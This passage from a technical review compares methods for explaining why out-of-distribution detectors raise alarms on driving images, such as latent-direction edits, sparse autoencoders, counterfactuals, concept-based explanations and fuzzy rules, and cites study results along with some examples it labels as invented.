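2. Pick two of them, add noise to the first and have the model predict its clean version.
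3. Measure the squared error between this prediction and the second image.
4. Compute how the error changes with the code of the word "car". This gradient gives a direction that makes the first image more or less like the second.
5. Collect 10,000 such gradients and break them down into a smaller set of directions.

The last step uses either principal components or a sparse autoencoder. Adding a multiple of a direction to the code of "car" then changes the generated cars.

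They tested the method on simple shapes with known factors of variation. The recovered directions covered 94% to 97% of the true space of variation. About 95% of the recovered space was correct for squares and triangles, but only 73% for circles. This shows that the method finds the right space, but not whether it finds the right axes within that space, because rotated axes would score equally well.

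A vision-language model rated how much pairs of edited images from the large model SDXL differed, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the sparse autoencoder, the pairs scored 4.79 for difference in the intended attribute and 1.61 for difference in the background. The concepts were animals, people, cars and monsters. Unlike these, a weather edit should change the background, so the ratings don't show how cleanly the method would separate rain from darkness.

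To compare methods that edit with different strengths, Yamamoto and colleagues limit how much the whole image may change and count how often the target attribute appears. Under the strictest limit, their own method succeeded in 41% of cases and Concept Sliders, an earlier method, in 17%. Under the loosest limit, the rates were 81% and 76%. A comparison that ignores side effects can therefore make a method look competitive.

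### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. In the version Skierś and colleagues use, the encoder turns the vector v into a list of activations,

h = TopK(W₁(v − b)),

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then reconstructs the vector as W₂h + b. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to minimise the squared error. Each column of W₂ is a direction, and its entry in h is a *feature*, which shows how strongly that direction is present.

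ELROND sets k = 32, so every gradient must be a combination of at most 32 directions. Unlike principal components, these directions need not be perpendicular, so rain and darkness could have separate directions that overlap. But if the two always occurred together, a single direction for "dark and wet" would use one of the 32 instead of two.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, interpret features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5 by looking at the images that activate a feature most, adding the feature's direction during generation, and searching for an input that activates it as strongly as possible. The images that most activated one feature had no object in common, and adding its direction produced only greyish strokes. The optimised images showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, which revealed that the feature responds to diagonal composition.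 An engineer using only one of these methods could easily have misnamed the feature or been unable to name it.

A feature's name can also depend on the denoising step. A feature for human figures produced clear figures at two of the three steps where it was most often active, and plain images at the third. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore interpret each feature separately at each of these steps.

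### Whether the directions survive a new seed

SeFa gives the same directions every time for the same generator, apart from their sign. Methods that use randomly sampled images can give different results with a different sample, as Shen and Zhou warn, although they don't measure how much the results vary. Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 images partly to reduce this effect.

Retraining the generator is a harder test because the weights change. If the new generator were only a rotated copy of the old one, with rotation matrix R, its first step would use ARᵀ instead of A. SeFa would take the eigenvectors of RAᵀARᵀ, which are the old directions rotated by R, in the same order. These directions would have new coordinates but produce the same image changes for the engineer. Real retraining can also change what the generator has learned. Neither Shen and Zhou nor Härkönen and colleagues compared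 retrained copies of a model.

In work on diffusion models, "seed" often means the starting noise of one image. Zeng and colleagues describe their directions as stable across seeds, meaning that the directions work for different images from the same model. This doesn't show that the directions would reappear if the model were retrained.

Training a sparse autoencoder introduces another random seed, which can change the features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on a language model's activations and changed only the seed. About 30% of the features in one large autoencoder also appeared with another seed. TopK autoencoders were less stable than an older type that penalises total activation. The percentage may differ for images, but ELROND uses a TopK autoencoder, so its features should be tested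 the same way.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can recover each concept separately if the connections between concepts are sparse enough and several other conditions hold. The recovered concepts may come in any order, and each may differ from the original by an invertible, possibly nonlinear, transformation. Nobody can confirm the conditions directly for street photographs. An engineer who retrains a sparse autoencoder should therefore name its features again from their effects on images, even if the diffusion model has not changed.

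## Testing any detector by editing images one factor at a time

Once engineers can add rain to a photograph by moving its code along a latent direction, they can use the edited images to test a detector that shares nothing with the generative model. They change only the rain, in steps, and record the detector's score at each step. They need nothing else from the detector. Repeating this for light, fog and other factors gives the detector's sensitivity profile. Unlike the profile of a single latent dimension, this profile describes the score used to raise the alarm.

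### Three ways to measure the response

Let s(t) be the detector's score after an edit of strength t, with s(0) for no edit. Three numbers can summarise the response to a factor:

- The *slope* is the rise per unit of edit over the first step, (s(t₁) − s(0))/t₁.
- The *total change* is s(T) − s(0), where T is the strongest edit tested.
- The *smallest crossing edit* is the lowest t at which the score exceeds the alarm threshold.

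They can rank factors differently, as these invented scores show. The threshold is 10, and the percentages are shares of the strongest edit.

| Factor | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Slope per 1% | Total change | Smallest crossing edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.20 | 5 | None |
| Darkness | 4 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0.15 | 8 | 40% |
| Fog | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 0.05 | 14 | 80% |

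Rain has the steepest slope, fog causes the largest total change, and darkness needs the smallest edit to cross the threshold. The size of that edit matters most for explaining alarms, since rain alone never causes one here despite its steep slope. The slope is still useful, because light rain uses up two-thirds of the margin below the threshold. The total change depends on where the test stops. If it stopped at 60%, darkness would have the largest total change, and fog would tie with rain.

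All three measures also depend on what 100% means for each factor. An engineer could put the factors on a common scale based on how often each intensity occurs on the road, or how much it worsens the driving network's steering. The test should cover many images, because a street that is already dark needs less darkening than a bright one to cross the threshold.

### Undoing factors in a flagged image

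To explain a single alarm, the engineer reverses the procedure, undoing each factor in the flagged image to see which correction brings the score below the threshold. Suppose a dark, rainy image scores 15, again with a threshold of 10. These scores are also invented:

| Version of the image | Score |
|---|---|
| Dark and rainy (original) | 15 |
| Dark, rain removed | 7 |
| Rainy, darkness removed | 6 |
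| Both removed | 4 |

Removing either the rain or the darkness stops the detector from flagging the image, and neither would trigger it if added alone to the dry, bright version. The explanation therefore has to name the combination of the two. In other images, no single correction may be enough, and the engineer would have to try pairs.

Neither a reasoner's alarm nor a successful correction shows that the driving network would have failed, so the engineer should also run that network on the edited images.

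The generative model must also be able to represent the flagged image. A model trained only on dry streets may be unable to represent rain. Since the detector is separate, the engineer can train the generative model on a wider range of weather without causing the detector to classify that weather as in-distribution.

### A precedent for classifiers

A *counterfactual explanation* is an edited image that leads to a different output. *Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which finds such edits for image classifiers. It trains StyleGAN2 together with an encoder and penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs on the original and reconstructed images. Without this penalty, the generator could omit details the classifier uses, such as signs of disease in a retinal photograph.

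A program then changes each style coordinate in both directions across many images and averages the effect on the classifier's output. It keeps the coordinate with the largest effect, sets aside the images that this coordinate explains, and repeats the search on the rest. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it found coordinates that controlled features such as eye shape and whether the ears were pointed.

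StylEx can explain one image by ranking single changes or by combining them. Testing every combination of k changes would take 2ᵏ images, so StylEx adds the most influential remaining change at each step until the classification flips.

An engineer could replace the classifier's output in StylEx with a detector's score, but would have to drop the rule that ignores a coordinate if increasing and decreasing it both raise the average output. A detector's score may well rise when a street image becomes either darker or brighter than usual, so this rule could discard brightness.

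### Counterfactuals for anomaly and OOD detectors

*Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to anomaly detectors. Its generator takes an image, a target score and a number identifying a "concept", and returns an edited image. Training rewards realistic images, small changes, scores near the target, and concepts whose effects a second network can distinguish.

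In one test, the normal images were cyan digits and the digit one in any colour. For an anomaly outside both groups, one concept turned it into a one and kept its colour, while the other coloured it cyan and kept its shape. Both edits are correct explanations, so a method that returned only one would have missed the other. The concepts are only numbered, so a person still has to label them. The generator also learns to lower one detector's score, so it may exploit that detector's flaws, and each detector needs its own generator.

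*AR-Pro* (2024) likewise uses a generative model to repair an anomaly and then evaluates the repair with the detector. It covers detectors whose overall score combines a score for each input feature, and uses this structure to define a good repair.

In *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, Pohland and Tomlin (2025) measured whether counterfactuals help to name the right cause of low competency. Their "competency" score multiplies a classifier's highest class probability by the estimated probability that the image is in distribution. They used 600 low-competency images from each of two datasets, simulated lunar terrain and German speed limit signs. Each set of 600 had 100 images for each of six causes: unfamiliar objects, brightness, contrast, saturation, noise and pixelation.

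They then asked LLaMA 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to name the cause, with or without a counterfactual beside the original. The table shows their three most promising methods.

| Counterfactual | High competency restored: lunar | Signs | Cause named correctly: lunar | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 18.8% | 19.0% |
| Plain autoencoder reconstruction | 88.7% | 74.7% | 34.7% | 30.8% |
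| Latent code adjusted to raise competency | 98.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 29.8% |
| Most similar latent code from familiar images | 99.5% | 91.3% | 37.2% | 29.2% |

Without a counterfactual, the language model recognised over 90% of the pixelated images but at most 10% of any other group, which is little better than always answering "pixelation". Most of the improvement from adding a counterfactual came from noisy images, where recognition rose from 6% to at least 73% on the lunar dataset. Recognition of brightness changes stayed at 7% to 21% across both datasets, which is discouraging for explaining alarms caused by lighting. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, the language model correctly named at least 98% of the causes without a counterfactual, but only for the six causes it had learned.

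These counterfactuals can change several properties at once, so the language model has to identify which change matters. Editing only one named factor removes that step. It also avoids a problem with two other methods that Pohland and Tomlin tried, which adjusted the pixels directly. These methods restored high competency in over 95% of cases on the signs, but their edits were often hard to see or introduced unrealistic artefacts. The smallest change that stops a detector from flagging an image may therefore not explain why the image was flagged.

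Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, use counterfactuals for detection itself. For each class other than the predicted one, they use training examples to find a nearby counterfactual in the classifier's internal representation. They average the distances to these counterfactuals and divide the average by the image's distance from the training mean. A small result suggests an OOD image, because such images tend to lie close to the boundaries between classes. With the better search method for each dataset, the average AUROC was 0.935 on CIFAR-10, 0.971 on CIFAR-100 and 0.926 on ImageNet-200.

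The explanation is a set of similar training images. When a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 mistook an 8 for a 3, the closest training images from another class were 2s. These images suggest that the shape is unfamiliar but don't identify a factor. For a flagged night scene, a person would have to notice that the street scenes in the retrieved images were all brighter. Stoica and colleagues illustrate these explanations with individual cases and acknowledge that their practical value is hard to assess.

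### Profiles of real detectors

In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) measured something close to a full sensitivity profile. They trained detectors on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs altered in 19 ways, each at five strengths. The table gives the AUROC for four of these alterations, averaged over the five strengths.

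| Detector | Brightness | Contrast | Fog | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial VAE | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Glow, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Glow, gradient | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| CovariateFlow, combined score | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The adversarial VAE adds a GAN-style discriminator, whose output contributes to the detector's score. This model detects changes in brightness well but changes in contrast poorly. Glow does the reverse when its score is the size of the likelihood's gradient with respect to the pixels, but not when its score is the likelihood itself. A detector's profile therefore depends on both its network and its scoring rule. CovariateFlow, the researchers' own flow model, combines the two rules by adding how far the likelihood and the gradient size each are from their training averages.

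The plain VAE's AUROC of 0.06 for contrast is a strong response in the wrong direction, so a threshold on high scores would miss these images. A profile should therefore keep the sign of each change. Noise raises the likelihood-based Glow score and fog lowers it, so their effects might cancel and the detector might miss an image with both, though these tests altered only one property at a time.

Averaging across edit strengths can also hide a detector's response. For changes in colour saturation, the likelihood-based Glow detector had AUROCs of 0.24 and 0.12 at the two lowest strengths, then 0.69, 0.88 and 0.92 at the higher ones. The average of 0.57 suggests almost no response, although the detector responded strongly at most strengths.

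### When factors interact

One-at-a-time tests miss effects that appear only when factors change together. Two 2026 studies of driving found such effects in perception and driving models, but neither tested OOD detectors.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested five object-detection models on a stop sign in the CARLA driving simulator. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun altitude with four levels of obstruction, which gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Among the weather settings, fog density and sun altitude had the greatest effect. In their results for one model, YOLOv8, predictions varied most in dense fog with the sun below the horizon.

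A one-at-a-time test starting from clear daylight would cover only 11 of the 243 weather combinations and would leave out fog at night. Variation in predictions is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it can be low even when the models fail seriously. In one scene with an altered stop sign, the five models' predictions converged because all of them had low confidence.

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tested driving models in VISTA, a simulator built from recorded drives. They changed up to three of five factors: scene, season, weather, time of day, and other road users. Switching from rural to urban roads lowered performance by 31.2% on average, and switching from day to night lowered it by 31.0%. Both changes together lowered it by only 28.6%, while switching from spring to summer and from day to night together lowered it by 81.0%.

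These averages may mix different driving models. For example, only models trained on spring scenes can contribute to the spring-to-summer figure. Results for a single model are therefore more informative. One that used features from BLIP-2, a pretrained vision-language model, had these success rates after training on rural summer days:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 100% | 92.1% |
| Urban | 60.6% | 84.8% |

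If the losses added up, urban driving at night would have a success rate of 52.7%, but the actual rate was 32.1 percentage points higher. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lights may make edges easier to see. Another possible reason is that the recorded night drives used easier roads. Editing the same urban image from day to night would rule this out by keeping the road the same.

### Shapley values and Sobol indices

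For two factors, the interaction is the score with both, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither. In the invented rainy image, this is 15 − 6 − 7 + 4 = 6. *Shapley values* divide the total change among the factors by adding them in every possible order and averaging each factor's contribution:

- Rain adds 2 if it comes first and 8 if it comes after darkness, so its value is 5.
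- Darkness adds 3 if it comes first and 9 if it comes after rain, so its value is 6.

The values sum to 11, the difference between the original score of 15 and the corrected score of 4. They would be the same if rain always added 5 and darkness always added 6, so they don't show the interaction, and the engineer should report it separately.

With n factors that are either present or absent, exact Shapley values require 2ⁿ versions of each image, which is 32 for five factors and 1,024 for ten. Sampling some of the orders in which factors are added takes less computation but gives an approximation.

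*Sobol indices* describe how factors affect the score across a range of scenes, rather than for one alarm. They divide the score's variance into parts due to each factor alone and parts due to interactions between factors. Suppose rain and darkness each occur in half the scenes, independently of each other, and the scores are the four invented ones. The variance is then 17.5, of which rain alone accounts for 36%, darkness alone for 51% and their interaction for 13%. A factor's *total index* includes its interactions, so it is 49% for rain and 64% for darkness.

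A common way to estimate these indices needs N(n + 2) images, where N is the number of random samples and n is the number of factors. With 1,000 samples and five factors, that is 7,000 images, so the calculation is practical during testing but not in a moving car. The standard indices also assume that the factors are independent, so rain under a bright sky would count as much as rain under a dark one, even if bright skies were rare when it rains.

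### Errors in the edited images

An edit meant to add rain may also darken the scene. If the detector's score rises by 6, and darkening the original image by the same amount raises it by 4, rain accounts for about 2, assuming the factors don't interact. Classifying the image before and after the edit can reveal such side effects, and an edit that changes only brightness, by the same amount, then serves as the control.

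Encoding and decoding a real photograph can also change its score before any edit. Suppose a detector flags images that score above 10. A photograph scores 14, its unedited reconstruction scores 9, and the reconstruction with the rain removed scores 8. Reconstruction alone brought the score below the threshold, and removing the rain lowered it by only one more point. Researchers should therefore compare each edit with the unedited reconstruction. If the reconstruction is no longer flagged, editing it can't explain why the detector flagged the photograph.

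Reconstruction alone may often clear the flag. In Pohland and Tomlin's tests, it restored high competency for 75% to 89% of the images. Their score is computed with the same autoencoder, which tends to raise the score of its reconstructions, so the share may be lower for a separate detector. The engineer should report how many flagged images the control excludes, since the remaining images may be the easiest to reconstruct. StylEx's penalty could reduce the problem if it compared detector scores instead of classifier outputs, but the detector would then help to train the generative model.

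The detector may also respond to traces that the generative model leaves in the image, such as slight blur. In tests by Viviers and colleagues, increasing Gaussian blur lowered the AUROC of the likelihood-based Glow detector from 0.44 to 0.05 and raised that of the gradient-based version from 0.55 to 0.86. A generator that blurred its output could therefore cause the likelihood-based detector to classify an edited image as in-distribution and the gradient-based one to classify the same image as out-of-distribution.

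Unedited reconstructions show the traces a generative model always leaves, but not those that grow with the strength of the edit. To check for the latter, the engineer can make sham edits, which move the code just as far along directions that don't visibly change the scene. If these raise the detector's score as much as the rain edit does, the rain result isn't credible. The engineer can also repeat the test with a different kind of generative model, whose traces should differ.

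To check the editing method, the engineer can add rain to a dry CARLA frame with the generative model and compare the detector's score with its score on CARLA's own rainy version. If rendered rain raises the score by 3 and generated rain of similar intensity raises it by 7, side effects or traces of the edit may explain the difference. A detector trained on photographs might flag every rendering, so this comparison may need a version of the detector trained on simulated images. Similar increases for both kinds of rain would support the editing method, but the generative model could still leave different traces in real photographs.

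## Explaining alarms without a generative model

Explaining an alarm with edited images requires a generative model that can render the scene without adding artefacts that change the detector's score. Other methods do without one by looking for recognisable patterns inside the classifier that the detector monitors, or by measuring the weather and light directly. A good test for all of them is whether an engineer could learn from the result that heavy rain, for example, caused the alarm.

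### Concepts inside the classifier

A *concept* is a property that a person can recognise, such as "furry dog skin". Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, represent each concept as a direction in a classifier's internal features. They look for a set of concepts that accounts for a detector's scores:

1. Take the classifier's features for an image at one layer.
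2. Compute how strongly each patch of the image points along each of 100 concept directions.
3. Use a small network to rebuild the features from these concept scores alone.
4. Run the rest of the classifier and the detector on the rebuilt features.

If the detector still separates familiar images from OOD ones, the concepts contain most of the information it uses. *Detection completeness* measures this as

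(AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (AUROC with original features − 0.5).

If rebuilding the features lowers the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.86, completeness is 0.36/0.40, or 0.9. Training rewards both completeness and *concept separability*, which measures how much the concept scores differ between images the detector flags and images it passes. For a single concept, separability is the squared difference between the two groups' mean scores, divided by the total squared deviation from those means.

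Choi and colleagues tested five detectors on a classifier of 50 kinds of animal, with photographs of places as the OOD images. Concepts trained only to reproduce the classifier preserved at least 97% of its accuracy above chance, but their detection completeness was 0.67 to 0.77. Training them for the detector as well raised this to between 0.94 and 0.97. An explanation of what the classifier recognises can therefore omit much of what its detector responds to.

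The method explains a single image by comparing its concept scores with the average for familiar images of the same predicted class. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph from the places dataset as a collie, and the detector failed to flag it. The photograph contained dog-like fur, and its score for "furry dog skin" was as high as a typical collie's.

This method would not identify heavy rain so easily. Rain that hid a collie's coat would lower the fur score, but so would darkness or mud on the lens. The method also learns from a separate set of OOD images, so it might learn a concept for rain if that set included rainy images. Choi and colleagues suggest that a generative model could supply such images, but the method would then no longer avoid the need for one. They tested scenes and textures, not weather, and did not study whether the explanations help people.

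They say their method treats the detector as a black box, but it requires the detector to compute its score from the classifier's features. A β-VAE that runs beside a steering network works from the pixels, so rebuilding the steering network's features would not change the β-VAE's score.

High completeness on one set of images also guarantees little about completeness on another. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove that the error in reproducing a model's output is at most L times the error in rebuilding its features, where L limits how fast the output can change with the features. Both errors are averages over the same distribution of images, so a small error on images of dry streets doesn't limit the error on images of heavy rain.

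### Concepts with labels

Concepts that come with labels don't need to be named afterwards. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) train a network to predict labelled properties such as shape and size, then test whether its predictions for a new batch of images differ from those for familiar images. They rank the changes by each property's share of the summed test statistics. When they changed size in simple synthetic images, it correctly ranked first. With labels for rain intensity, the same procedure could show that rain had changed the most.

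The result describes a batch, however, so it can't explain the alarm for a single frame. One version also uses a chi-squared test, so a property can rank higher just because it has more values. Even when nothing has changed, the test statistic averages 39 for a property with 40 values and 2 for a property with three. An engineer should therefore check which changes are statistically significant before comparing their shares.

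The concept predictor can also fail in the conditions it is supposed to identify. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) lists this as one of three ways such systems fail. A low-level change in the image alters the predicted concepts even though the true concepts are the same. For example, heavy rain could make a network detect fewer pedestrians, and the explanation would then attribute the alarm to the traffic instead of the rain.

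### Sparse autoencoders on classifiers

Two studies from 2026 find concepts without using labels by training sparse autoencoders on a classifier's activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder at each of several layers of two ImageNet classifiers. Their detector, SAID, compares an image's sparse code with the average code of its predicted class and averages the similarity over the layers. On eight datasets of unfamiliar content, its mean AUROC was 0.924 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other detectors. With ResNet-50, the lead was only 0.896 to 0.893. SAID also had the best average on altered or restyled versions of familiar content.

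The researchers named each direction by giving GPT-5.5 the training images that activated it most and asking what they had in common. These names can only describe what the training images contain. If no training image showed heavy rain, no direction could be named "heavy rain", and rain streaks might instead activate a direction called "mesh-like patterns".

GPT-5.5 wrote the concept labels, then judged whether the most active concepts fitted 200 familiar images, 200 with unfamiliar content and 200 with altered appearance. The concepts fitted the familiar images best, and the gap was larger in later layers. A poor fit supports the alarm but doesn't identify its cause. Because GPT-5.5 was judging its own labels, people might have judged the fit differently.

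SAID's early layers look more promising for identifying weather. In two-dimensional plots of the sparse codes, ImageNet-C images, whose alterations include fog and changes in brightness, clustered by type of alteration at layers 4 and 7. By the final layer, most of them overlapped with familiar images. An engineer could store a separate average code for fog, darkness and rain, as SAID does for each class, and report the one closest to a new image's code. Karmacharya and colleagues didn't test this, and it would require example images of every factor.

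The plots also suggest why other concept methods may have trouble with weather. Choi and colleagues take their features from just before the classifier's final pooling step, and the other 2026 study uses the last layer. A classifier that has learned to recognise a dog in any weather may have discarded most of the weather information by those layers.

*When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) covers medical images. For each class, the researchers add up the 20 sparse directions with the highest average activation. They then push an image's activation a short way along the combined direction and measure how much the predicted class's score rises. The rise should be small for a familiar image, whose activation already points that way, and larger for an OOD image.

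This gave the best AUROC of 13 methods on retinal scans (0.937, against 0.902 for the runner-up) and on tissue slides (0.953 against 0.947). On endoscopy images it reached 0.796, behind two older detectors at 0.841 and 0.826. The OOD images mostly showed diseases or tissue types missing from the training data, not changes in lighting or image quality.

A clinical expert who did not know where the images came from recognised shared features in the groups of images that most activated a direction, such as the opening of the pylorus, and picked out the OOD images that lacked them. But the researchers had chosen those OOD images because they barely activated the direction, so the result doesn't show how often the explanation works. The explanation also identifies only what is missing. For a street scene, it might be "no visible lane markings", which could be due to rain, snow or worn paint.

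### Whether the concepts return after retraining

Neither study reports whether its concepts reappear with a new random seed. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this for sparse autoencoders on vision models. They changed only the seed, matched the directions from each pair of runs as closely as possible, and computed the average cosine similarity between matched directions. The average was about 0.5 for a TopK autoencoder on the vision model DINOv2. They interpret this as roughly half the concepts returning, but the average would be the same if every direction had rotated by 60 degrees. They made the directions much more stable by requiring each one to be a weighted average of real activations.

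SAID uses TopK autoencoders, which Paulo and Belrose found less stable than the type that Chhetri and colleagues use. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines stability across training runs in more detail, using 96 autoencoders trained on the language model GPT-2. On average, a direction had a 75% chance of a close match in another run, but most directions reappeared in either almost every run or almost none. The unstable directions were active less often, and together they covered much the same subspace in every run.

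If this also holds for images, a direction for a rare condition such as heavy rain would be at particular risk. Retraining might preserve its information but divide it differently, for example between two directions that each respond to both rain and fog. SAID could still detect OOD images once its class averages were recalculated, but someone would have to name the directions again.

### Rules on measured conditions

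Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, relate an object detector's mistakes directly to the conditions in which it makes them, without using a latent space. They ran YOLOv5 on street photographs from BDD100K and recorded whether it missed an object. For each photograph they used human labels for weather, type of scene and time of day, and computed brightness, contrast, clearness and blur from the image.

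Their program groups similar conditions around a typical example p. A photograph with conditions o belongs to the group to the degree

μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖²/σ²),

where σ² reflects the spread of the group. Membership is therefore partial, which makes the rules "fuzzy". Each rule predicts from the conditions whether the object detector is reliable. Unless the program rescales the measurements, brightness dominates the distance, since a difference of 20 in brightness adds 400 to it and a difference of 0.3 in clearness adds only 0.09.

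The program learned ten rules from 6,127 photographs, and two of the rules marked unreliable conditions. Both describe city streets, one on clear nights with a brightness of about 18 and the other on overcast days with a brightness of about 111. An engineer can read and question such rules without knowing how the object detector works.

None of the ten typical examples appears to be rainy, although BDD100K has a label for rain. Salvi and colleagues derive a list of approved weather from the rules. The list omits rain, so the system would not operate in rain, but no rule links rain to missed objects. The rain label also doesn't distinguish drizzle from a downpour. The method accepts numerical measurements, such as millimetres of rain per hour, and engineers can supply their own typical examples, so they could make it recognise heavy rain. On the road, a sensor or another network would have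 to replace the human labels.

The rules were much less useful as a live monitor. In the approved conditions, the object detector missed something in about 41% of the validation photographs, and the monitor caught only 4% of these misses. It raised an alarm on 3.2% of photographs, and about 55% of those alarms were correct, only slightly better than chance. It caught none of the misses that Salvi and colleagues classed as hazardous, though there were only about 11 of them. They point out that it rarely interrupts driving unnecessarily, but the same would be true of any monitor that almost never raises an alarm.

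### The invisible gorilla effect

A detector's response to a factor can depend heavily on the factor's colour, although explanations based on factors assume that the response is roughly the same whatever the factor looks like. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images containing artefacts such as ink marks. They found that most detectors were better at catching artefacts that resembled the part of the image the classifier relies on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score, a common detector, was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

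Two experiments support colour as the cause. In the first, the researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts in skin photographs, and charts in the colour of a lesion were still easier to detect than black ones (0.961 against 0.938 for the Mahalanobis score). In the second, they added small squares to chest X-rays for a classifier trained to identify enlarged hearts. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, but after the researchers darkened the hearts in all the images and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect.

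On average, detectors based on a classifier's internal features lost 7.1 percentage points of AUROC when the artefact's colour was unlike the lesion's, while those based mainly on its output lost 1.5. Anthony and colleagues think this is because colour varies widely in the training data, and many feature-based detectors give less weight to directions with high variance. Removing the five directions most sensitive to the artefacts' colour narrowed the gap for several detectors, but randomly changing colours during training did not do so reliably.

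"Ink" is therefore too broad a factor for a sensitivity profile, and "rain" may be as well. Pale streaks against a dark road might affect a detector more than dark drops on the lens, especially if the driving network relies on pale lane markings. This is a guess, since the study used small artefacts and no street scenes. An engineer could check it by varying the colour and brightness of the rain separately from its intensity.

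The effect can also lead to an explanation that gives the wrong cause. Suppose pale raindrops raise a detector's score by 5 and a dark patch of mud raises it by 1. The explanation would be "rain", even if the mud was hiding a pedestrian. In the skin images, black ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 9 percentage points and purple ink by 20, although detectors often missed both.

### How the approaches compare

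A method can name heavy rain only if someone has supplied a label, a measurement or example images for it. The table includes the two approaches that use generative models.

| Approach | Labels needed | Factors covered | Access to the detector | Response to an unlisted cause | Stability on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions as reasoners | Images grouped by factor | Those chosen in advance | Built into the detector | General alarm with no reasoner active, unreliable in tests | About 10 of 32 β-VAE dimensions returned, on faces |
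| Editing one factor at a time | A name for each edit | Those the generative model can edit | Scores only | No edit clears the alarm | Not measured for the GAN directions |
| Concepts of Choi and colleagues | Unlabelled OOD images, names added later | Mostly animal parts and textures | Scores on rebuilt classifier features | Unusual concept scores, no name | Not measured |
| Labelled concepts of Wijaya and colleagues | A label for every concept | Labelled concepts | None, has its own test | Missed or blamed on a listed concept | Not measured |
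| Sparse autoencoders on classifiers | None for training, names added later | Patterns in the training images | Classifier activations, has its own score | Alarm with missing or mismatched concepts | Similarity of about 0.5 for TopK on DINOv2 |
| Fuzzy rules of Salvi and colleagues | Conditions and the object detector's mistakes | Measured conditions | None, predicts the object detector's mistakes | No warning unless a measured condition changes too | Conditions keep their names, stability of rules not measured |
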